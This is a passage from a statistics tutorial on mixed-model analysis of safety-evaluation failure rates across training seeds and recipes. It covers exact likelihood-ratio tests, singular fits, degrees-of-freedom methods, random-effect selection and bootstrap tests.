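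The evaluator's data do not divide into many independent blocks. Dividing them by checkpoint gives dependent blocks, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts and an unusually hard prompt raises all eight failure rates. Dividing by prompt does not work either, because a less safe checkpoint fails more often on all 200 prompts. Even after removing the prompt effects, the evaluator has only eight blocks, one per checkpoint. More prompts or answers would make the measurement of each block more precise but would not add more blocks.

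In a chapter of *Random Effect and Latent Variable Model Selection* (Dunson, 2008), Crainiceanu adds that blocks may also differ in size because of missing data or an unbalanced design. This can happen in a safety evaluation if, for example, some checkpoints answer fewer prompts than others or the judge fails to return a label.

### Simulating the exact distribution

Crainiceanu and Ruppert derived the exact distribution for any sample size. Their result applies to models with normal errors and one variance component besides the residual. Let X be the matrix of fixed effects, with p columns, and Z the matrix that assigns each of n observations to one of K seeds. Let μ₁ to μ_K be the eigenvalues of the matrix Z′(I − X(X′X)⁻¹X′)Z. They measure how much information the design contains about differences between seeds after allowing for the fixed effects. Finally, let λ be the ratio of the seed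 variance to the residual variance. If the true seed variance is zero, the restricted statistic has the same distribution as

```
max over λ ≥ 0 of   (n − p) · ln(1 + N(λ)/D(λ)) − Σ ln(1 + λμₗ)

N(λ) = Σ wₗ² · λμₗ/(1 + λμₗ)
D(λ) = Σ wₗ²/(1 + λμₗ)  +  (wₗ² summed over l = K + 1, ..., n − p)
```

where the w's are independent standard normal draws and the other sums run over the K seeds. The first term grows as a candidate value of λ accounts for more of the spread between seeds. The second subtracts a penalty that also grows with λ. When chance alone has produced little spread, the maximum is at λ = 0 and the statistic is zero.

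The evaluator can fit the example into this form by averaging the five answers to each prompt and giving each combination of recipe and prompt its own fixed mean. In a balanced design, this loses practically no information about the seeds. It gives n = 1,600, p = 400 and K = 8. Six of the eigenvalues are 200 and two are zero, because four checkpoints per recipe allow only three independent comparisons within each recipe. The simulation then takes five steps:

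1. Calculate the eigenvalues once.
2. Draw eight squared normal values, and one chi-squared value with n − p − K = 1,192 degrees of freedom for the remaining terms.
3. Evaluate the expression at λ = 0 and over a grid of positive values, and keep the largest result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated results that are at least as large as the observed 1.27.

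About 58% of the simulated values will be zero and about 9.5% will be at least 1.27. The exact 5% threshold is about 2.14, compared with 2.71 for the mixture.

Scheipl, Greven and Küchenhoff (2008) present *RLRsim*, an R package that runs this simulation. It is fast because the amount of work depends on the number of seeds, not the number of answers. In one of their examples, 10,000 draws took 0.4 seconds, while simulating 10,000 data sets and refitting the model to each took 55 seconds. In their simulation study, with samples of 50 to 500 observations, the two methods performed equally well. The 50:50 mixture always gave too few false positives and had less power.

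The package's help page, *Restricted Likelihood Ratio Tests for additive and linear mixed models*, gives defaults of 10,000 simulated values and 200 grid points. The November 2025 release, *RLRsim* by Scheipl and Bolker (2025), accepts models fitted with lme4, which Messing used.

When the design is balanced, an F-test gives the same answer without any simulation. The formula 6(F − 1 − ln F) increases with F whenever F is above 1, so ranking possible results by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by F. The exact p-value is the probability that F is at least 1.8:

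```
p = P(chi-squared(6) > 10.8) = e^(−5.4) × (1 + 5.4 + 5.4²/2) = 0.095
```

Lu and Zhang (2009), in *The equivalence between likelihood ratio test and F-test for testing variance component*, proved the corresponding result for the ordinary likelihood ratio in a balanced design with one grouping factor. They also simulated the exact 5% thresholds for this test. With 20 observations per group, the thresholds were 0.63 for two groups, 1.71 for ten and 2.23 for fifty, so even with fifty groups the threshold is clearly below 2.71.

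### Other random effects in the model

The exact formula allows only one random effect besides the residual. The evaluator could stay within this limit by treating prompt means as fixed, but an unbalanced study often needs several random effects, such as those for prompts, wordings and base models. Greven, Crainiceanu and colleagues (2008), in *Restricted likelihood ratio testing for zero variance components in linear mixed models*, extend the method by treating the other random effects as if they were known. They subtract the predicted values of those effects from the data, which leaves a model with only the tested effect, and use the exact distribution for that reduced model as an approximation. In RLRsim, the user supplies three fitted models: one with all the effects, one without the tested effect, and one with the tested effect alone.

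Scheipl and colleagues demonstrate this on repeated skull measurements of growing children. They test whether growth rates vary between children, in a model that already allows each child a different starting level. The test statistic is 0.87 and the simulated p-value is 0.16. The 50:50 mixture would give 0.18, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters in this example.

The main alternative is a parametric bootstrap, which refits both models to every simulated data set. It makes fewer approximations but can be slow. According to the chapter in Dunson, 10,000 simulations for six subjects with 50 observations each took 4.5 hours in R on a server of the time. The chapter also describes a compromise, which fits a simple approximation to the statistic's distribution using a small number of bootstrap samples. Wiencierz, Greven and Küchenhoff propose another shortcut, which moves the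 untested random effects into a more complex error term and then transforms the data so that the exact result applies approximately.

All these methods assume normally distributed outcomes. Failure rates averaged over many answers are close enough to normal, but single yes-or-no answers are not. *An Approximate Restricted Likelihood Ratio Test for Variance Components in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Chen, Xiao and Staicu, 2019) handles such data by replacing the answers with approximately normal "working responses", which one method of fitting generalized mixed models calculates. It then applies the tests for linear models to those values.

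### Several variances at zero

An evaluator with nested training runs, like those of Chang and colleagues, might ask whether base models and post-training seeds together add any variance. The null hypothesis then sets both variances to zero, and the mixed model can truncate either estimate at zero.

If the two untruncated estimates are independent, neither is positive a quarter of the time, exactly one is positive half the time, and both are positive a quarter of the time. In large samples, the statistic is zero in the first case, chi-squared(1) in the second and chi-squared(2) in the third. Its 5% threshold is therefore 4.23, compared with 5.99 for chi-squared(2) alone. Brazzale and Mameli use this case to introduce the chi-bar-squared distribution, the general name for a mixture of chi-squared distributions with different degrees of freedom.

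The weights change if the estimates are correlated. Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin (2025), in *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic*, confirm Self and Liang's formula for the weights, which a later paper had wrongly taken for a misprint. If ρ is the correlation between the two untruncated estimates, the weight of chi-squared(2) is arccos(−ρ)/(2π), the weight of chi-squared(1) is always 1/2, and the point mass at zero has the remaining weight.

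In a nested design, the correlation ρ is negative because the base-model estimate is calculated by subtracting the variation between post-training runs. For 25 recipes with three base models each and two post-training runs per base model, ρ would be about −0.63 if both variances were zero and the noise were known. The weights would be 36% for zero, 50% for chi-squared(1) and 14% for chi-squared(2), and the 5% threshold would fall to about 3.7. The R package *varTestnlme* (2020) calculates such weights for more general models.

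The threshold also depends on whether the model lets random effects correlate. If a prompt's difficulty can correlate with how much its failure rate changes from A to B, setting the variance of the change to zero also removes the correlation. The null hypothesis then fixes two parameters, only one of which is at the edge of its allowed range. *Likelihood ratio test for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (Baey, Cournède and Kuhn, 2017) shows that the test statistic in this case follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions with one and two degrees of freedom, with no point mass at zero. With equal weights, the 5% threshold would be 5.14, nearly twice the 2.71 for a single uncorrelated effect.

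The wrong mixture can also produce too many false positives. *Reconsidering the asymptotic null distribution of likelihood ratio tests for genetic linkage* (Han and Chang, 2008) examines a test for whether one gene affects several traits. Earlier papers and a widely used program had assumed that each trait's estimated gene variance was positive half the time, independently of the others. But in this model a single factor affects all the traits, so the estimated variances become positive together. Simulations with two traits gave two positive estimates 86% of the time, none 14% of the time, and never exactly one. For five traits, a statistic of 14 had a p-value of 0.003 under the published mixture and 0.025 in the simulations.

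The test of σ²_seed can also go wrong when an untested variance, such as σ²_sp, is truly zero. The software may truncate the estimate of that variance too, which changes the distribution of the statistic for σ²_seed. The results of Baey and colleagues don't cover this case, because they require every untested variance to be above zero.

Self and Liang published a solution for this case in 1987, and Kopylev and Sinha published a different one in 2011. Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues traced the disagreement to an error in the older paper, which had in effect allowed the untested parameter to go negative under the alternative hypothesis. The size and direction of the effect depend on the correlation between the two estimates:

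- With no correlation, the 50:50 mixture remains correct in large samples.
- With a positive correlation, part of the point mass at zero moves to chi-squared(2). At ρ = 0.5 this part is 1/12, and a test with the 2.71 threshold has about 7% false positives instead of 5%.
- With a negative correlation, no mixture of chi-squared distributions is correct. The 50:50 mixture gives too few false positives, increasingly so as the correlation strengthens. Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues propose an adjustment that closely matched 100,000 simulated data sets.

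In the evaluator's design, the estimates of σ²_seed and σ²_sp would have a correlation of only about −0.06, because the seed estimate is so much less precise. The small number of seeds is a far bigger problem for the mixture than a zero σ²_sp would be. The theory soon becomes impractical as more variances are zero, and Brazzale and Mameli describe the limiting distribution as awkward to derive once more than four parameters lie at the edge of their allowed range.

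Stringer and Negrea (2026), in *Testing Linear Combinations of Multiple Variance Components*, let a variance component go negative as long as the total covariance matrix of the data remains valid, so zero is no longer at the edge of the allowed range. They compute the p-value with a parametric bootstrap. For the simple hypothesis that several variances are all zero, they note that the classic F-test is already exact and easy to run.

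Their method is mainly useful for comparing variance components with each other. Chang and colleagues, for example, attributed more of the variance between models to the base model than to the post-training seed, but the intervals overlapped widely. Stringer and Negrea show that such estimates can mislead. In one textbook data set with 60 measurements, the first variance component was estimated to be about five times the second, and the test for equality gave a p-value of 0.17. In another, with 144 measurements and a different design, the ratio was almost the same but the p-value was close to zero. In both data sets, an F-test clearly showed that neither component was zero. Their bootstrap had the wrong false-positive rate in some highly unbalanced designs.

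### Whether seeds belong in the model

A test of σ²_seed is useful when a claim is about the seed variance itself. Someone who reports that retraining changes a model's safety has to rule out sampling noise, and the F-test does that. For the eight checkpoints in the previous section, F would be about 10 and the p-value far below one in a million, but the evidence of seed variance is weak for the eight in this section.

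An unusually small F can also be a sign of a mistake. If seeds had no effect, F would fall below 0.2 only about 2% of the time. A value that low might mean the developer stopped each training run when its failure rate on these prompts reached a target, which would make the averages artificially similar. The likelihood-ratio statistic cannot be used to detect this, because it is zero whenever F is below 1.

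For deciding whether a model should contain a seed effect, the test has too little power. Lu and Zhang give the formula for a balanced design. When seeds do add variance, F is larger than under the null hypothesis by a factor of (0.68 + σ²_seed)/0.68, so its chance of passing the 5% threshold is

```
power = P(chi-squared(6) > 12.59 × 0.68/(0.68 + σ²_seed))
```

The next table gives the results for eight checkpoints and the power the test would have if each checkpoint had answered 1,000 prompts five times, which would reduce the noise variance to 0.136.

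| True SD between seeds (points) | Power, 200 prompts | Power, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 87% |
| 1.0 | 53% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 99% |

With 200 prompts, a seed standard deviation of 0.75 points would increase the standard error of the difference between A and B by about a third. The test would still fail to detect this seed variance two times in three. An evaluator who drops the seed effect after a non-significant test would therefore often get a standard error that is too small.

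The test's power also depends heavily on the number of prompts, even for the same checkpoints with the same seed variance. Extra prompts reduce the noise, which makes a given seed effect easier to detect. The test can miss a large seed variance when there are few prompts, and even a trivial variance becomes significant with enough of them, so the p-value partly reflects the number of prompts.

The model needs a seed effect if the claim is about future runs of the two recipes, but not if it is about only these eight checkpoints. This is true whatever the p-value from the test for seed variance.

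An interval for the seed variance is more informative than the p-value. Under the normal model, 7.34/v follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, so the 95% limits for v are 7.34/14.45 and 7.34/1.24, or 0.51 and 5.9. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.68, replacing the negative lower limit with zero, and taking square roots gives a standard deviation between seeds of 0 to 2.3 points. That range includes both no seed effect and the 2.1 points that Chang and colleagues measured for post-training seeds.

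## When the seed variance is estimated as zero

A third team trains two other recipes with four seeds each. Every checkpoint again answers the same 200 prompts five times, and the failure rates, in percent, are:

| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.9 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| B | 8.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 8 |

The team fits a mixed model by REML and gets an estimated gap of 2 points between the recipes, an estimated seed variance of exactly zero and a p-value of 0.0006. Four seeds per recipe are too few to show that the seed variance is zero, and the p-value is this small only because it was calculated as if it were. The results therefore don't establish that retraining makes no difference with these recipes, or that B is almost certainly safer, even on these 200 prompts.

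### How a fitted variance reaches zero

As in the previous section, noise alone would give the measured rates a variance of 0.68 squared points. The team's rates vary less than that. Their squared deviations from the two recipe averages add up to 2.60, and dividing by six degrees of freedom gives 0.43. Subtracting the noise leaves −0.25 for the seed variance, which REML replaces with zero. The standard error of the gap then contains nothing but noise:

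```
standard error = √(0.68/4 + 0.68/4) = 0.58 points
z = 2/0.58 = 3.43,   p = 0.0006
```

Statisticians call this a singular fit. A fit is also singular if it estimates the correlation between two random effects as exactly plus or minus one, because one effect then determines the other. With three or more correlated effects, a fit can be singular even if the output shows no zero variance or perfect correlation. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) describes such a case, from a psychology experiment in which 56 people responded to 32 items. The full model had eight random effects per person and eight per item, and its estimates looked reasonable. But four independent dimensions accounted for all the estimated variation between people, and five accounted for all the estimated variation between items. Bates and colleagues wrote an R function, rePCA, that checks for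 this.

Some programs don't report a singular fit. Bolker and colleagues' *GLMM FAQ*, a guide to mixed models in R, explains that the function lme and the package glmmTMB estimate variances on a logarithmic scale, where zero would be minus infinity. So they return a tiny positive number, such as 0.000001, usually with a warning about something else. A seed variance that small in their output means the same as zero.

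The guide says singular fits commonly result from too many random effects or from factors with very few levels. It recommends more than five or six levels for a random factor. Many analysts treat factors with fewer levels as fixed, but that doesn't work for training seeds nested in recipes. Eight fixed seed effects would account for every difference between the eight checkpoints, including the difference between A and B, so the data couldn't support a claim about the recipes.

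### How often a real seed variance looks like zero

Suppose the true seed variance is also 0.68, which is a standard deviation of 0.82 points between runs. It doubles the variance of each checkpoint's measured rate, from 0.68 to 1.36. The sum of squared deviations divided by 1.36 follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. REML estimates zero whenever that sum is below 6 × 0.68, so the probability is

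```
P(chi-squared(6) < 3) = 1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) = 0.19
```

With three seeds per recipe there are four degrees of freedom, and the probability is 1 − 2e^(−1), or 26%. The same calculation for other seed effects gives:

| True SD between seeds (points) | Estimated as zero, 3 seeds per recipe | 4 seeds | 12 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.82 | 26% | 19% | 3% |
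| 1.0 | 19% | 12% | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 3% | under 0.1% |

So an estimate of zero from eight checkpoints is fairly good evidence against a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points, but weak evidence against one of 0.5 or 0.8. For the team's data, the restricted likelihood is only about three times as high at a seed variance of zero as at 0.68. The 95% interval for the seed standard deviation, calculated as in the previous section, runs from 0 to 1.19 points.

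How much seed variance a zero estimate can rule out also depends on the noise. If each checkpoint had answered only 20 prompts five times, the noise variance would be 6.8, and REML would estimate the seed variance as zero 27% of the time even if the true standard deviation were 2.1 points, the value Chang and colleagues measured for post-training seeds. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of a zero estimate when the true standard deviation is 0.82 points falls from 19% to 1.4%.

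Real variances are commonly estimated as zero in other fields too. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (Karl, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) simulated shelf-life tests of drugs, with ten production lots measured at seven time points. The fitted model estimated the lot variance as zero in 25% of data sets when differences between lots made up 10% of the total variance, and in 8% when they made up 20%.

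### What the zero does to the p-value

If the seed variance is wrongly estimated as zero, the standard error is too small. With a true seed variance of 0.68, the standard error of the gap is √(1.36/4 + 1.36/4), or 0.82 points. The singular fit gives 0.58, which is too small by a factor of √2.

To get the false-positive rate, suppose the two recipes are equally safe. With normal errors, the gap between the two averages is independent of the spread of the runs around those averages. Looking only at the data sets with a small spread therefore leaves the distribution of the gap unchanged. In those data sets the gap still has a standard error of 0.82, but the test divides it by 0.58 and calls it significant when the ratio exceeds 1.96:

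```
P(|gap|/0.58 > 1.96) = P(|Z| > 1.96/√2) = P(|Z| > 1.386) = 0.166
```

A nominal 5% test gives a false positive in 16.6% of the singular fits. The rate is the same with three seeds per recipe, although singular fits are then more common. It rises with the true seed variance, from 5% when the variance is zero to 9% for a standard deviation of 0.5 points and 35% for 1.5 points.

These rates apply to a claim about the 200 prompts in the test. A claim about similar prompts adds the variant × prompt term to both the true and the reported standard error, so the missing seed variance matters less. With the value of 40 from the first section, the rate in singular fits falls from 16.6% to 10.5%.

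A simulation study that counted false positives over all data sets could easily miss the problem. The following table, for a seed standard deviation of 0.82 points and four seeds per recipe, separates the singular fits from the others:

| Critical value | False positives, singular fits (19%) | Other fits (81%) | All fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal if singular, otherwise 6 degrees of freedom | 16.6% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
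| Always normal | 16.6% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Always 6 degrees of freedom | 8.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% |

The test in the top row looks almost perfect on average because the non-singular fits produce too few false positives, which offsets the excess in the singular ones. With three seeds per recipe, the false positive rate is 5.1% overall, 16.6% in singular fits and 1% in the others. In the non-singular fits, the spread between runs was large enough to be detected above the noise, so the estimated standard error is seldom far too small, and the critical value of 2.45 reduces false positives further.

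The average rate describes how the procedure performs before anyone has seen data. If the seeds really do add variance, the relevant rate is the one for singular fits, because the team already knows that its fit is singular.

The simple t-test on the eight run averages does not solve this. It is exact over all data sets, but it gives about 17% false positives in those where REML would estimate zero, because an unusually small spread among the run averages also shrinks its standard error. On the team's data, its p-value is 0.005. Using the model's standard error of 0.58 with six degrees of freedom gives a more cautious p-value of 0.014.

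The team can also calculate how large the seed variance would have to be to overturn the result. If the seed variance were known, the 2-point gap would be significant at the 5% level for any standard deviation between seeds up to 1.18 points. The interval for that standard deviation extends to 1.19, just past this limit. The evidence still favours B, but much less strongly than a p-value of 0.0006 suggests. More seeds would help most. If the team can't run more, it can use a Bayesian prior to bring measurements of similar recipes into the model.

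### Degrees of freedom at zero

The software uses 1.96 or 2.45 depending on how it calculates the degrees of freedom. The R package lme4 doesn't report degrees of freedom, and so gives no p-values for fixed effects, because no simple rule works for every design. Other packages add approximate degrees of freedom.

The Satterthwaite method, in the R package lmerTest, starts from a property of the chi-squared distribution. If V is the estimated squared standard error, and it behaves like a rescaled chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom, its own variance is 2V²/ν. Solving for ν gives the formula:

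```
ν = 2V² / Var(V)
```

The software estimates Var(V) from the uncertainty in the variance components. For the comparison of recipes, V is half the variance between runs. If the true variance between runs is v, its estimate has a variance of 2v²/6, and the formula gives ν = 6.

The Kenward-Roger method also enlarges the standard error to account for uncertainty in the estimated variance components, and chooses the degrees of freedom to match. The package pbkrtest implements it. Bolker and colleagues consider it probably the most reliable option for linear mixed models, though it can be too slow for large data sets.

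Both methods depend on the estimated variances, so a variance estimate of zero causes problems. According to Karl and colleagues, the statistics program SAS then treats the zero as adding no uncertainty to the Satterthwaite calculation. For the team's data, this leaves only the uncertainty in the noise variance, which has about 1,200 degrees of freedom, so the critical value drops from 2.45 to 1.96.

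The jump can decide whether a gap between recipes is significant. For example, if the variance between runs is 1% above the noise variance in one data set and 1% below it in another, their standard errors are both about 0.58 points. But the gap has to exceed 1.43 points to be significant in the first data set, and only 1.14 points in the second.

The containment method avoids the jump by counting degrees of freedom from the design, whatever the estimated seed variance. The seeds are nested in the recipes, so eight checkpoints minus two recipe averages leave six degrees of freedom. R's lme function uses a similar rule, based on the grouping level at which each effect varies, and also gives six. Bolker and colleagues warn that lme's rule gives wrong answers for models in which the effect of a condition varies between groups.

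Another R package, mixeff, withholds Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger results for the example in its *Inference Where Standard Mixed-Model p-values Break Down*, a singular fit to repeated measurements of several people. Its stated reason is that the derivatives these methods need are undefined at the boundary. The package still prints the ordinary test with normal critical values but labels its reliability "low", and it offers a parametric bootstrap.

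### A variance just above zero

A tiny positive estimate can cause the opposite problem. Karl and colleagues studied the tests that drug makers use to set expiry dates. The maker measures several production lots over months or years and must show that each lot's average stays within specification. Their example has 14 simulated lots, each measured nine times. The lots did not truly differ, but the researchers picked a data set in which the estimated variance between lots was 1.9% of the total.

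For the average of one lot at month 24, the Satterthwaite method gave one degree of freedom and containment gave 111. The critical value for a one-sided 95% limit was therefore 6.31 with Satterthwaite and 1.66 with containment. The estimate and standard error were the same, so the margin below the estimate was 3.8 times as wide with Satterthwaite. The Kenward-Roger method also gave one degree of freedom, and its standard error was larger.

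This happens because of how a mixed model predicts the average of one observed lot. If lots do not vary, the prediction draws on all 126 measurements and is precise. It depends mostly on that lot's own nine measurements if lots vary a great deal. As the lot variance grows from zero, the variance of the prediction rises steeply at first and then levels off. In this design, half of the total rise occurs by the time lots account for 10% of the variance in the measurements.

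The Satterthwaite method approximates this curve by its tangent at the estimated value. The curve is steep near zero, so the tangent greatly exaggerates how uncertain the standard error is. The tangent gives 0.84 degrees of freedom, which SAS reported as 1, while the curve itself would give 3.4.

These very wide limits affect decisions. In simulations where lots did not differ, a calculation with known variances supported a 48-month expiry date in 99.5% of data sets, containment in 78%, and the Satterthwaite method in 62%. Karl and colleagues recommend containment where the software offers it, but do not claim it is optimal. When lots aged at different rates, the coverage of containment's nominal 95% limits fell as low as 91%.

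In a safety evaluation, one observed lot corresponds to one trained checkpoint. A developer about to deploy run 3 of recipe B might predict that checkpoint's failure rate with the mixed model, which also uses data from the other runs. The degrees of freedom for this prediction could collapse as they did for the lot.

The straight-line approximation does no harm for the difference between recipes, because the squared standard error, 2(σ²_seed + noise)/S, is linear in the seed variance. In a balanced design, the Satterthwaite method gives six degrees of freedom for any positive seed variance, however small. Consistent with this, the same model in Karl and colleagues' worked example gave 13.2 degrees of freedom for the average over all lots at month 24, close to the 13 expected from 14 lots. But when the seed variance is estimated as exactly zero, the degrees of freedom for a comparison of recipes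 jump from six to about 1,200, which makes the test too lenient.

### Keep the seed effect or drop it?

Many analysts respond to a singular fit by removing the term that caused it. If that term's variance estimate is exactly zero, removing it doesn't change the other estimates or their standard errors, as Bolker and colleagues point out. But it can change the degrees of freedom, and a policy of removing terms that look unnecessary will also remove some whose variance estimates are small but positive. Psychologists and linguists have argued about such policies since 2013.

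Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, advise researchers who test a hypothesis to use a "maximal" model, which includes every random effect that the design justifies. Their main concern is random slopes, which allow the effect of a condition to differ between people or between test items. The variant × prompt effect is a random slope, and omitting it made the standard error too small in the earlier example with 500 prompts. In their simulations of eight experimental conditions, maximal models did well on both false positives and power, according to *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*. Barr and colleagues allow simpler models when the maximal one does not converge.

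Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that this protection reduces power. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions, with no true random slopes. Over 10,000 data sets, the maximal model had a false-positive rate of 3.0% and detected a real effect 36.4% of the time. A model without slopes had a false-positive rate of 5.1% and detected the effect 45.5% of the time. They argue that anyone who wants fewer false positives should openly choose a stricter significance level instead of relying on a model that is conservative by an unknown amount.

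They propose starting from the maximal model and removing terms as long as the fit does not get significantly worse, at a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05. When the simulated slopes varied slightly, this procedure had more power than the maximal model. Its false-positive rate rose above 5%, but not much above the maximal model's highest rate. With only 30 people and 10 items, the maximal model gave too many false positives over a wide range of slope variances.

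Bates and colleagues make the same case with real data. In the experiment with 56 people and 32 items, they removed nine of the twelve variance components that the data could support, and the fit did not get significantly worse (p = 0.27). The conclusions about the experimental conditions were the same under every model. They stress that removing a term means only that the data give no significant evidence for it, not that its variance is zero.

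Advocates of maximal models can reply that the loss of power may be small. Barr and colleagues had found a similar loss in a similar simulation and considered it negligible. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* found a milder loss than Matuschek and colleagues did. In the simulations of *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models*, including an unnecessary slope reduced power slightly, while omitting a real one severely inflated the false-positive rate.

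Karl and colleagues also found evidence against automatic selection when they let a standard criterion, AICc, choose between models with and without lot effects. When the lot variance was 10% of the total and the average product was close to its limit, the selected models supported the expiry date in 44% of data sets, compared with 26% for a calculation with known variances. The selected models often omitted a small but real lot effect.

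The seed effect is a random intercept, a shift in the overall level of one unit, and most of this dispute is about other kinds of terms. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* describes including all possible random intercepts as uncontroversial. Even the simplest model of Matuschek and colleagues kept intercepts for people and items. But their intercepts cancelled out of the comparison, because every person saw both conditions. Each training seed belongs to only one recipe, so its intercept becomes part of the difference between A and B, and omitting it does the same kind of damage as omitting a random slope in their experiments.

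The table compares five policies on the design with eight checkpoints, as a test of the argument for selection. "Tested" means the evaluator runs the exact test for seed variance from the previous section and drops the seed effect if the p-value is above the threshold. False positive rates are for a true seed standard deviation of 0.82 points. Power is the chance of detecting a 2-point gap when the true seed variance is zero.

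| Policy | Seed effect dropped (SD 0.82) | False positives (SD 0.82) | Power (no seed variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep; model's standard error with 6 degrees of freedom | never | 3.3% | 76% |
| Keep; t-test on run averages | never | 5.0% | 81% |
| Tested at 0.2 | 36% | 6.7% | 85% |
| Tested at 0.05 | 61% | 10.3% | 90% |
| Always drop | always | 16.6% | 93% |

Matuschek and colleagues are right that keeping an unnecessary term reduces power. If seeds didn't matter, dropping the seed effect would raise power by 12 points over the t-test. Their lenient threshold of 0.2 is also much safer than the conventional 0.05. But with eight checkpoints, the test for a seed effect has low power, so selection at 0.2 still gives a third more false positives than it should. The test seldom misses larger seed effects, and at a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points, selection at 0.2 has a false-positive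 rate just under 6%.

The earlier advice to keep the seed effect therefore still applies to a claim about recipes. The extra power from dropping it depends on seeds adding no variance, which published measurements of seed effects make unlikely. Bolker and colleagues suggest not testing random effects that are part of the experimental design, and mention the term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for dropping them after such a test. Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units, as the pooled test of 4,000 answers per recipe did.

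If both recipes start from the same base models, the analysis needs a base model × variant term, because the effect of the recipe may differ between base models. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, explains that a random slope can be estimated only for factors that vary within a unit, and only if there are several observations of each unit under each condition. The recipe varies within each base model, so the term can be separated from the variation between runs if there are two or more post-training runs per recipe and base model. With one run of each, the two can't be separated, but the paired t-test on the base models accounts for both.

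A simulation can test whether dropping a variance term does harm only if the simulated data include that variance. *The pleasure of effort*, a psychology study, removed random slopes from its models because models with them often failed to converge or were singular. It then replaced the outcomes with random normal numbers 5,000 times and found false-positive rates of 5.2 to 5.5%. But the random numbers contained no differences between people in how they respond to a condition, so the simpler model was correct for the simulated data by construction. A team that drops the seed effect and then simulates answers without one would get the same false reassurance.

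### A near-zero variance read as consistency

Small variance estimates can also mislead when the variance itself is the finding. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied why language models tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion sounds true. Their measure of this bias is 0 if plausibility makes no difference to a model's judgments of validity, and 1 if it fully determines them. They tested ten models with and without instructions to reason step by step, in up to three wordings, which gave 57 data points.

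Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a mixed model relating the bias to the prompting style and to how similarly a language model represents validity and plausibility internally. They gave each of the ten language models a random intercept and estimated the variance of these intercepts as 0.001, with a standard error of 0.028. They took this small variance to mean that the relationships were largely consistent across the language models.

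The estimate is too imprecise to rule out variation between models. Taken at face value, the standard error is consistent with a variance of up to about 0.056, or a standard deviation between models of 0.24, which is larger than the average effect of the prompting style (0.188). A standard error poorly describes the uncertainty of a variance near zero, because the possible errors are so lopsided, but a better interval from ten models would still be wide.

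More importantly, the random intercept shows only whether some language models are more biased overall than others, after allowing for the two predictors. Testing whether the prompting style has the same effect in every language model would require random slopes, which the fitted statistical model did not include.

The effect did vary between models in the published results. With the original prompts, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias by 0.289 in Qwen2.5-14B and left it practically unchanged in Qwen3-32B. The ten reductions average 0.181, with a standard deviation of 0.086. A paired analysis of these reductions gives a standard error of 0.027, compared with 0.016 in the published regression.

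The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is large enough to remain clearly significant after this correction. The link between internal similarity and bias is less certain. Its coefficient was 0.557 with a standard error of 0.233, and the p-value of 0.017 was based on a normal distribution. If the strength of that link also differs between models, the true standard error is larger, and a 22% increase would make the result non-significant.

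## Bootstrap, permutation and simulation with eight trained models

The developer with eight checkpoints measured failure rates of 14, 10, 12 and 8% for recipe A and 9, 7, 11 and 5% for recipe B. The t-test gave B's 3-point advantage a p-value of 0.15, but it assumes that run averages follow a normal distribution. The likelihood-ratio test gave a lower value, 0.085, because its chi-squared distribution is wrong for so few runs. The developer can instead generate thousands of artificial data sets and count how many show a difference at least as large as the real one. The resulting p-value depends heavily on how the data sets are generated.

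### Simulating from a fitted model

A parametric bootstrap simulates data from a fitted model in which the null hypothesis is true. To test the difference between the recipes on the eight run averages, the developer takes these steps:

1. Fit the null model, in which both recipes share one average. Maximum likelihood gives a mean of 9.5% and a variance between runs of 58/8, or 7.25.
2. Draw eight new rates from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and label four of them A and four B.
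3. Fit the models with and without a recipe difference to the new rates, and record the likelihood-ratio statistic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated statistics that are at least as large as the observed 2.97.

The bootstrap p-value is about 0.15, which agrees with the t-test. The variance used in the second step doesn't affect this result, because multiplying all the simulated deviations by the same factor leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. The variance would matter if the developer recorded the raw gap between the recipes instead of the likelihood ratio. The simulated gaps would then have a standard deviation of 1.90 points, and the p-value would be 0.115, because the simulation would treat an uncertain variance as known.

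The test for seed variance has a different null hypothesis, so it needs a different simulation:

1. Fit a model that has no seed effect but keeps the recipe difference, the prompt effects and their interactions.
2. Simulate a complete set of answers from it.
3. Fit the models with and without a seed effect, and record the restricted likelihood-ratio statistic.
4. Repeat, and compare the observed statistic with the simulated ones.

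With the noise variance of 0.68 assumed earlier, the observed statistic is about 39, and none of 10,000 simulated values will be nearly that large. For the evaluator whose statistic was 1.27, the bootstrap p-value would be about 0.095, as in the exact simulation.

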